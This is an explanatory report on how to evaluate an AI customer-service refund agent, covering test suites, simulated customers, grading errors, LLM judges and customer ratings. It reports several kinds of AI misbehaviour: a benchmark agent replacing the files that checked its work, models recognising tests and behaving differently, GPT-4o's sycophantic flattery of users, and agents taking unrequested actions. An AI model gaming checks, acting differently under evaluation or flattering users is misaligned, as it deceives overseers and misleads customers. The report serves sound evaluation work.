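### What tests can do that live data cannot

The retailer can test rare situations without waiting for them to occur. It can write 200 scenarios in which a customer gives the wrong order number, claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour or directly asks for somebody else's address. These scenarios test for fault C without revealing any real person's address, because every address in the sandbox is invented.

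Testing can also reproduce fault D on demand. The team runs the real connector in the sandbox with the stand-in payment provider and delays the provider's reply by six seconds, long enough for the connector to send the instruction again. The provider then records two payments for every refund, and the final-state check fails immediately.

A suite also lets a team compare two versions of an agent on identical requests, whereas in live traffic each version gets different customers. Suppose the current version passes 460 of 500 scenarios and a new one passes 470, with twenty scenarios going from fail to pass and ten from pass to fail. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the gain may be luck. But the team can read the ten conversations that got worse and rerun those scenarios before any customer uses the new version.

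Changing one part of a test can help locate the cause of a failure. When Sierra gave its agents the documents they needed for each banking task, the best success rate rose only to about 40%, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* also tests agents that speak on the telephone, using the same 278 tasks as the text version. Text agents without reasoning passed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents passed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with accents, noise and interruptions. By May 2026, Barres considered most of the gap between voice agents and those text models closed.

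### Simulated customers and real ones

Test results with simulated customers carry over to real customers only if both behave alike. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters by keeping the same GPT-4o agent and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

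The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with simulated customers to those it always completed. Its average success rate on these tasks with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the difference was larger at some levels of difficulty. Tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, while those that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of the second difference comes from the method, since a task that never succeeded in simulation can't do worse with people.

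The differences between groups are relevant to fault B. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks when the customer spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when the customer spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the researchers could recruit only 22 people for the older African American group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. All participants considered themselves at least proficient in English, so the study doesn't measure how agents treat customers who struggle with the language. It does show that testing with a single simulated customer can miss a gap between groups of real customers.

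Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, built on GPT-5.2. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models played customers who were too easy to serve. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give their details at the start, so the agent had less need to ask for them.

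Participants in both studies were acting out instructions, and a person who really wants £90 back may be more persistent. Neither study gives a correction that the retailer could apply to its own results. In the second study, the agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following instructions, so a simulator that is harder for the agent isn't necessarily more realistic.

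One possible remedy is to make the simulated customers more varied. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives them different personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. But when Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, even though some of its behaviour became more human. They recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions still hold.

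The retailer could also build its scenarios from a random sample of production conversations, replacing the personal details but keeping the customers' own wording, including their mistakes and omissions. The suite would then include second-language customers in their real proportion. However, someone has to work out the correct outcome of each conversation. If the retailer uses what the agent did as the expected answer, every conversation with fault A becomes a test that the agent can pass only by making the wrong promise.

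Recorded conversations also contain no replies to new questions. If a new version of the agent asks for a photograph of the coat, a simulator has to invent the customer's reply. Before launch, the retailer may have no agent conversations to draw on, though it could start with chats that its human staff handled.

### Errors in the scoring

A test can also give the wrong result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing result shows the agent completed the task. They examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

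τ-bench was one of the ten. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks. Its score of 38% was higher than that of the GPT-4o agent. A few other tasks required the agent to state a piece of text from the database, and an agent could pass those by printing the whole database.

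The retailer could easily make the first mistake. An agent that refuses every request passes every scenario in which refusal is correct. The suite would not reveal Fault B if all its second-language customers asked to return items after the 30 days, so it also needs second-language customers who are entitled to refunds.

Zhu and colleagues found flaws in other suites that made scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, an agent could replace the files that checked its work and score 100% without completing any task. In the part of OSWorld that tests how agents use a web browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the suite's release. This made one agent's measured success rate 28 percentage points too low.

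Even when a check works as intended, its results may differ from customers' judgments. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed τ-bench's check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants couldn't see the database, so their judgments aren't always better than the check's. But the check doesn't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal, and it can reject an acceptable solution that its designers didn't foresee.

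Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, and some of its items take little work. A team can check the suite with an agent that does nothing, which should fail, and a program that carries out the correct steps, which should pass. If every agent fails an easy task, someone should read the conversations, because the task may be impossible. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to an agent that improves scientific software. It keeps the final test data away from that agent and uses a separate agent to compute the scores.

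Outsiders can check and correct a public suite, but nobody outside the retailer will do this for its private one. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known errors in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and offers a version without them. Sierra has also revised its airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits, including one from Amazon.

Keeping a test suite private has an advantage, however, because a model may have memorized a public suite's tasks during training and score well for that reason. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was older than τ-bench and so could not have been trained on it. Artificial Analysis recently added an agent benchmark with a private test set to its index of model performance.

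### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias the results in either direction: a model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. It scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models therefore contain some information about whether they are in a test, but this doesn't establish that they act on it.

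Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The retailer can't make this adjustment to a model it rents, because it can't access the model's internals.

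There is no direct evidence on whether refund agents recognise tests, but an agent could easily tell that an ordinary sandbox is one. Every customer might be called "Test User", every price a round number and every order dated the same day. Building scenarios from production conversations would remove many of these signs. The retailer could also compare the agent's results on a type of request in the suite with its results on the same type from real customers. If the agent did better in the suite, it might have recognised the test, or the suite's customers might have been too easy to serve.

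### When the agent changes after the test

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and policy. Even small changes in wording can affect them. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores how well agents keep their accuracy when testers reword the prompts, introduce faults or alter the structure of the inputs. The eight highest-ranked agents scored from 0.84 to 0.98 with reworded prompts. Most scored 1.00 both with faults and with altered input structure.

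Changing an agent's model can also change its behaviour, even if the company's instructions stay the same. In the banking tasks, Sierra found that many models carried out the correct actions and then took others the customer hadn't requested, such as opening a fraud dispute when she had asked only for a replacement card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Opus 4.6.

The usual precaution is to rerun the whole suite before each change goes live and store the results with the agent and model versions that produced them. The retailer can't do this for a change it doesn't know about, and its traces may be the only sign that a supplier has switched models. Running a small part of the suite every night could also reveal the switch, but only if the new model behaves differently on those scenarios.

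The suite also needs updating. If the retailer extends its return window to 60 days, an agent that follows the new policy will fail every scenario still based on 30 days. A change in customers is harder to notice because the old scenarios keep passing. If the retailer expands abroad, a suite with the old proportion of second-language customers will seriously underestimate how often fault B occurs. Drawing new scenarios from recent conversations each month would correct the proportion, but only after those customers had begun using the agent.

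## Grading live conversations automatically

A test suite contains only the situations the team put into it. To find out how often an agent fails with real customers, someone has to grade real conversations, and the refund agent has far too many for people to read. Companies therefore use software to grade them and have people check some of the grades.

### From traces to verdicts

The team first decides which conversations to grade. LangChain suggests starting with 10% of production traces to limit the cost of the model judge, which for the retailer would be 10,000 conversations a month. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team has to pick conversations at random. Conversations that ended in a complaint are useful for finding faults, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest. The retailer must also have stored the messages, which traces leave out by default.

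Next, the team writes a rubric, the list of criteria the grader applies. For the refund agent, it might require that every statement about the return window match the policy, that every refusal have a reason the policy allows, and that no reply contain another customer's details. LangChain recommends a pass or fail on each criterion. On a five-point scale, graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and the team needs more conversations to detect a change.

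Fixed rules can check some criteria exactly, such as whether the agent checked the policy before paying a refund and whether the refund matched the order price. They cost little to run and always give the same result for the same trace. A rule can't easily determine whether a refusal was fair when the customer explained the problem in broken English, so the team leaves such questions to a model judge. The judge receives the rubric and the conversation, often with the tool calls and the policy, and returns a verdict with a reason.

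The rubric limits what the judge can report. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge scored whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The rubric had no criterion for tracking the cart or waiting for the customer to confirm an order. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about these two kinds of fault and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

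The notes had no effect because the company's software marked a conversation as failed only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. It marked none of the 100 conversations in one batch as failed, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The conversations came from generated scenarios that favoured complicated orders, so the judge might miss a smaller share of the faults in ordinary traffic.

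### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

To measure the judge's errors, the team compares its verdicts with labels that people assigned without seeing those verdicts. The team needs both sensitivity, the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of faultless conversations that it passes. (Some papers treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, which swaps the two terms.) The overall rate of agreement can't replace these figures, because a judge that passed every conversation would match the human labels for fault A, the false promise of 90 days, 99% of the time without ever finding the fault.

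Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% for fault A. Of the 1,000 faulty conversations in a month, it flags 900. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 others, which adds 1,980 false alarms. The dashboard therefore shows a failure rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate.

The team can work backwards from 2.88% to the true rate, because true and false alarms together make up the observed rate:

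observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For fault A, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in an epidemiology journal in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges.

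The retailer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only approximately, from its labelled set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose people have labelled 100 conversations with fault A and 500 without it. Even if the judge grades all 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 0 to 2.4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling 5,000 conversations without the fault, instead of 500, narrows the interval to about 0.5–1.5%.

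The same people could instead have read 600 random conversations and counted the faults. Their interval would be about 0.2–1.8%, narrower than the judge's. By Lee and colleagues' condition for when a judge is worth using, this judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only when a fault affects at least about 3% of conversations. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers, and human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of them, although a judge did better on an easier benchmark. A judge can still help find faulty conversations, which a small random sample does badly.

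LangChain starts with 20 or more labelled examples. Twenty are enough to show that a rubric is badly worded, but too few to estimate the judge's error rate. A judge that passed all 20 faultless conversations in a test could still wrongly flag up to 14% of such conversations in live traffic.

### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

Suppose the same judge looks for fault C, in which the agent gives out another customer's address. It catches 18 of the month's 20 cases. It also flags 2% of the other 99,980 conversations, or about 2,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations contains a leaked address. A reviewer who read 100 of them would have a 41% chance of finding no leak, and might reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't leak addresses.

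The correction is little help here. It gives the right answer, 0.02%, if the retailer knows that the specificity is exactly 98%. With an estimate of 98.1%, the corrected rate is 0.13%, more than six times the true rate. With an estimate of 97.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. To reduce the standard error of the specificity to 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about two million faultless conversations.

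A team that reads only flagged conversations can count the false alarms but not the faults the judge missed. For fault A, the judge passes 100 faulty conversations a month that nobody reads. The team needs to read some of the passed conversations too, and even then it would find only about one case of fault A per thousand read. If the judge flags nothing, the team has no flagged conversations to read, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction also has nothing to scale up, as in the batch with 23 defects.

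If a fault is rare, such as leaking a customer's address, the team can create examples by inserting an invented customer's address into copies of clean conversations. Running the judge on these copies would measure its sensitivity to similar leaks.

An even better option would be to replace the judge with a rule that compares every address in a reply with those on the customer's account. If the rule found the same 18 leaks and wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, the team would get 28 alarms a month, 18 of them real. The rule needs the original text, so it has to run before the retailer redacts addresses.

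### When the labelled set no longer resembles the traffic

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the fault becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is why half the labelled conversations can be faulty even when only 1% of the traffic is. The correction fails when the new conversations are harder or easier for the judge than the labelled ones.

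Suppose the retailer labelled only conversations in fluent English, then expanded abroad until 40% of its customers wrote in a second language. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of these customers' faultless conversations instead of 2%, its overall specificity falls to 96.8% and it flags 4.07% of all conversations. Correcting this with the old figures gives 2.35%, so the retailer would report that the rate of fault A had more than doubled when it was still 1%.

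Changing the agent's model can cause the same problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the observed rate elevenfold. In one comparison in Fiedler's case study, using one set of labels for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A retailer that wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better should therefore label conversations from both versions.

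### How accurate judges are on agents' transcripts

The judge in these examples is better than many that researchers have measured. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran airline and retail agents through 2,160 conversations with simulated customers, and two people labelled 120 of them. A judge built on GPT-4.1 mini read the messages and tool calls. When it graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But compared with the human labels, weighted to represent all the conversations, it wrongly passed 40% of conversations and wrongly failed 2%. People had failed about 43%, so the judge's sensitivity was only about 8% and its specificity was about 97%.

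In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for instance by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed six of them without the policy. When given the policy, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A fixed rule caught all 11 without using a model. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. The benchmark specifies whether a change is called for, but a company would have to work that out for each type of request. The rule also can't detect a permitted change with the wrong contents, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

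Other judges err in the opposite direction. *PROBE* (2026), which concerns agents' compliance with policies, compared a judge with people on 207 cases. The judge reported violations in 77% of cases and people in 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations, giving it a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 27%. Because error rates differ so much between judges, the retailer can't use a published figure for its own.

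Part of the difference may come from what the judge is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged clean runs just as often because the text it saw was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The support desk follows a script, so real conversations are probably harder to grade.

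Similarly, a judge cannot detect fault D, the double refund, even if it reads the whole trace. If it flags 2% of faultless conversations, it will also flag about two of the month's 100 double refunds by chance.

Judges do much better with a specific answer to check against. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge had notes on what the agent should achieve in each task. In a small sample, its agreement with a human rater was 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, reports a kappa of 0.89 on individual rubric criteria. Live conversations have no such notes, because nobody knew in advance what the customer would ask.

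Results have been weaker without them. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that, for every judge, at least 30% of the web-agent runs it marked as successful had failed. *CompliBench* (2026) reports that most models still struggle to detect broken guidelines in long conversations and locate where they were broken. In the same study, a small model trained for the task did better than leading general models, including on types of business it hadn't seen, so a specialised judge may be worth the effort.

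### Self-preference and panels of judges

A model judge tends to prefer text it would have written itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a measurement of this bias in GPT-4. If the retailer uses the same rented model for the agent and the judge, the judge may be too lenient because the agent's replies are worded much like its own. The retailer could rent the judge from another supplier, or have several judges vote.

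Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If they often fail on the same conversations, extra judges add little. For n judges, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation measures how closely two judges' errors coincide, averaged over all pairs of judges. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together.

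*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, using items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel did no better than its best single member, apart from a negligible gain on one dataset.

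Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were therefore worth only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

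When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so more independent votes don't guarantee a better verdict. Both studies used short texts, and the correlation between judges may be different for agents' transcripts.

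A panel also does not protect against a mistake in the instructions. If the retailer gives three judges the same outdated policy, they will all approve the 90-day promise. Their errors on fault A then have a correlation of 1, and the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2) = 1, so the three judges are equivalent to one.

### What the builder still decides

With a judge whose accuracy has been measured well, the retailer can estimate how often fault A occurs among its actual customers and track the rate from month to month, which a fixed test suite can't do. But the estimate depends on the retailer's choice of criterion, labels and judge.

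The outdated policy page that can hide fault A from a test suite can also hide it when live conversations are graded. If the judge and the labellers both work from that page, they all accept the 90-day promise. The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity may then be high, and the corrected rate of fault A will be close to zero. The correction removes differences between the judge and the labellers, so it can't remove an error they share.

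Labellers can also disagree when they have the correct policy. Im's two annotators read the same policy document and met to align their criteria, but they then agreed on whether the agent had complied in only 74% of conversations (a kappa of 0.31). Two equally careful people could therefore give the retailer different failure rates.

Automatic grading measures only the faults that its rubric covers. If the rubric covers only the politeness of refusals, the results will never show fault B, the refusal of valid refunds to second-language customers. The retailer can also try several rubrics and judges and publish the results with the fewest failures. A customer who sees the published rate cannot tell how many others the retailer tried.

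## Customer experience analytics

A rubric reflects the company's idea of a good conversation, which customers may not share. The company can easily collect customers' reactions by asking for ratings and counting how many gave up, asked for a person, or came back. These measures can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in the rubric, but only if customers notice and react to them.

### What each measure counts

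The table defines the usual measures and gives invented figures for the refund agent in September. Companies define the measures differently, so two suppliers' rates may not be comparable.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Refund agent, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | Survey answers of 4 or 5 out of 5 | All survey answers | 6,400 of 8,000 (80%) |
| Containment | Conversations that ended without a human joining | All conversations | 70,000 of 100,000 (70%) |
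| Confirmed resolution | Conversations in which the customer said that the answer helped | All conversations | 20,000 of 100,000 (20%) |
| Assumed resolution | Conversations in which the customer got an answer and left without asking for more help | All conversations | 45,000 of 100,000 (45%) |
| Repeat contact | Conversations after which the same customer made contact again within seven days | All conversations | 9,000 of 100,000 (9%) |
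| Negative sentiment | Conversations that a model classified as negative | All conversations the model classified | 12,000 of 100,000 (12%) |

A conversation counts as contained as long as no employee joined it. Of the 70,000 contained conversations, 65,000 also count as resolved because the agent gave an answer. In the other 5,000, the customer left before getting one. The sentiment figure includes customers who ignored the survey, but it is inferred by a model that can make the same kinds of mistakes as any model judge.

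The resolution rate depends heavily on how a company counts customers who stop replying. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each resolution. It counts a confirmed resolution when the customer replies with something like "That helped", and an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Greetings and clarifying questions don't count as answers, so Intercom doesn't charge for a conversation that the customer abandons after a clarifying question. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution.

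Under these rules, a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the company has set Fin to collect information first, a customer who asks for a person but then goes quiet also counts as resolved. Intercom still records a resolution when an employee steps in after Fin has answered, as long as the customer hasn't asked for more help.

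Some of Intercom's customers have objected to that last rule on its forum. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest complained that Intercom had counted an assumed resolution even though staff had stepped in because Fin's answer was wrong. In another thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer reviewed 40 conversations from four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved by Fin, but the customer judged that Fin had solved only seven of those 16, or 17.5% of the 40. Nobody has verified either account, and people who post complaints are not typical customers, so the threads illustrate how the rule works but don't show how often it produces a wrong count.

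Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* gives a stricter definition that requires the agent to confirm with the customer that it has resolved the request, so silence does not count as success. This would not affect fault A, because customers pleased with the 90-day promise will confirm that their question is settled.

### Who answers, who leaves and who never took part

The retailer has survey answers from 8,000 conversations and none from the other 92,000. For 8,000 answers picked at random, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But customers decide for themselves whether to answer. If everyone who ignored the survey was dissatisfied, only 6.4% of customers were satisfied, and if all of them were satisfied, 98.4% were. Neither extreme is believable, but more ordinary differences between the two groups also matter:

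true odds of satisfaction = odds among survey answers / how many times likelier satisfied customers are to answer

In the survey, satisfied customers outnumber dissatisfied ones 4 to 1. If satisfied customers are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, the true ratio is 2 to 1, and 67% of customers are satisfied. If satisfied customers are half as likely to answer, the true ratio is 8 to 1, and 89% are satisfied. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

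In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They caution that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may over-represent problems. The mix can also change over time, because as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. The retailer's score could therefore change from month to month even if the agent and its customers' opinions stayed the same.

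Fault B shows the effect of counting a customer's silence as success. Each month the agent wrongly refuses refunds to 500 second-language customers. If they all give up, containment is half a percentage point higher than if they all ask for a person. Their conversations also count as assumed resolutions, so a company paying Intercom's price would owe $495 for them if the software detected no frustration. Most of these conversations would also have ended without a human if the agent had correctly paid the refunds, so containment is about the same whether it pays these customers or wrongly refuses them.

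Customers also can't object to a mistake they don't know about. At the survey's 8% response rate, about 80 of the 1,000 customers affected by fault A give a score. Suppose all 80 are satisfied with the promise of 90 days, but only 64 would have been satisfied with the correct answer. The false promise then raises the month's score by 0.2 percentage points.

In fault C, the person harmed lives at the address the customer received but took no part in the conversation, so the survey goes only to the customer. In fault D, a customer might report a double refund but is unlikely to give the agent a low score for it.

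### When users approve of a worse answer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI ran the updated model on test sets and then in an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results from both the test sets and the A/B test looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried the model liked it.

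The update had also added thumbs ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to improve, which may be one reason the A/B test didn't reveal the problem. The retailer would make the same mistake if it adjusted its refund agent to raise the satisfaction score and then cited that score as proof of quality. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the case, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to blocking releases over concerns it couldn't measure precisely, even when A/B tests looked good.

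User feedback also helped expose the fault, which a small A/B test had missed. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and monitored how millions of people used the model and reacted to it over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI published no figures from that test, but controlled experiments indicate how much people favour an agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment,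 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the approving version more, and were more willing to use it again. But the approving version also made them more certain that they were right, and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the first two experiments, participants gave the higher rating to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. They didn't notice a bias; in the preprint, they described the approving and disapproving versions as objective about equally often.

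Cheng and colleagues note that they had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism and not from a preference for flattery. Either cause creates the same problem for a company reading its ratings, because an agent that correctly refuses a refund also has to give the customer unwelcome news.

Ratings from real use follow a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations classified as ones that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. For instance, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory or write a personal message that the user sent unchanged.

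Ratings fell well below average when users had already acted on such advice, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. But when users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, probably because most hadn't realised it was false. Fault A would produce the same contrast between customers who have tried to return their goods and those who have not.

The study doesn't establish that users preferred the distorting answers, since nobody knows how they would have rated different answers to the same questions. Such conversations were also uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million, the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Like the experiments, the study mostly concerns personal advice, where people have more pride at stake than when they buy a coat. The evidence is enough to show that a good rating doesn't prove an answer is correct,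 but we can't use it to estimate how far ratings would mislead the retailer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers discover some mistakes too late to report them in any survey. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out such applications, but Moffatt didn't read it and bought a full-price ticket.

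The chat took place on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt applied for a partial refund on 17 November, according to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Air Canada's employees then explained that the airline didn't allow applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chat, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". It still refused to pay. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable on 14 February 2024 and awarded $650.88 in damages. It reasoned that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, as Khan (2024) reports in *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

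If Air Canada had surveyed Moffatt at the end of the chat, it would have learned the opinion of a customer who had just received a clear and welcome answer. Moffatt discovered that the answer contradicted the linked page only by trying to use what the chatbot had promised. Comparing the reply with the page would have revealed the contradiction on the first day. The chatbot was probably much simpler than a modern agent, but the delay in discovering the error didn't depend on the technology.

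### What customers reveal that tests do not

Customer analytics shows changes in what customers ask, which a test suite can't predict. If a courier loses a lorry-load of parcels, the refund agent may receive 2,000 questions in a day about missing deliveries, and the retailer will see the rise within hours. Analytics also shows where customers have difficulty, such as when they rephrase the same question three times or leave at a particular step. Suppose 30% of them leave when the agent asks for a photograph of the item. A test using simulated customers who always have a photograph ready would miss the problem, and a judge that grades the agent's wording might find nothing wrong with the request.

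Breaking satisfaction scores down by type of customer makes faults easier to detect. Suppose only 10% of the survey respondents affected by fault B are satisfied, compared with about 80% of everyone else. Their 40 answers would lower the overall score by about 0.35 points, too little to notice. But if those 40 are among only 400 answers from second-language customers, that group's score would be 73%, seven points below other customers' scores. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

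The retailer can do this only if it records the language of each conversation. These customers must also answer the survey as often as others do, which is doubtful if it is in English. Even then, the gap could have many explanations, so somebody would have to read the conversations to discover that the agent was refusing valid refunds.

An A/B test can establish cause. The retailer randomly assigns customers to two versions of the agent, so the groups are alike on average in everything except the version they use. If each version serves 10,000 customers and containment is 70% with the old one and 72% with the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, and the retailer can be fairly confident that the new version caused the increase. This result doesn't show why containment rose. The new version could have given better answers or hidden the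 button for reaching a person.

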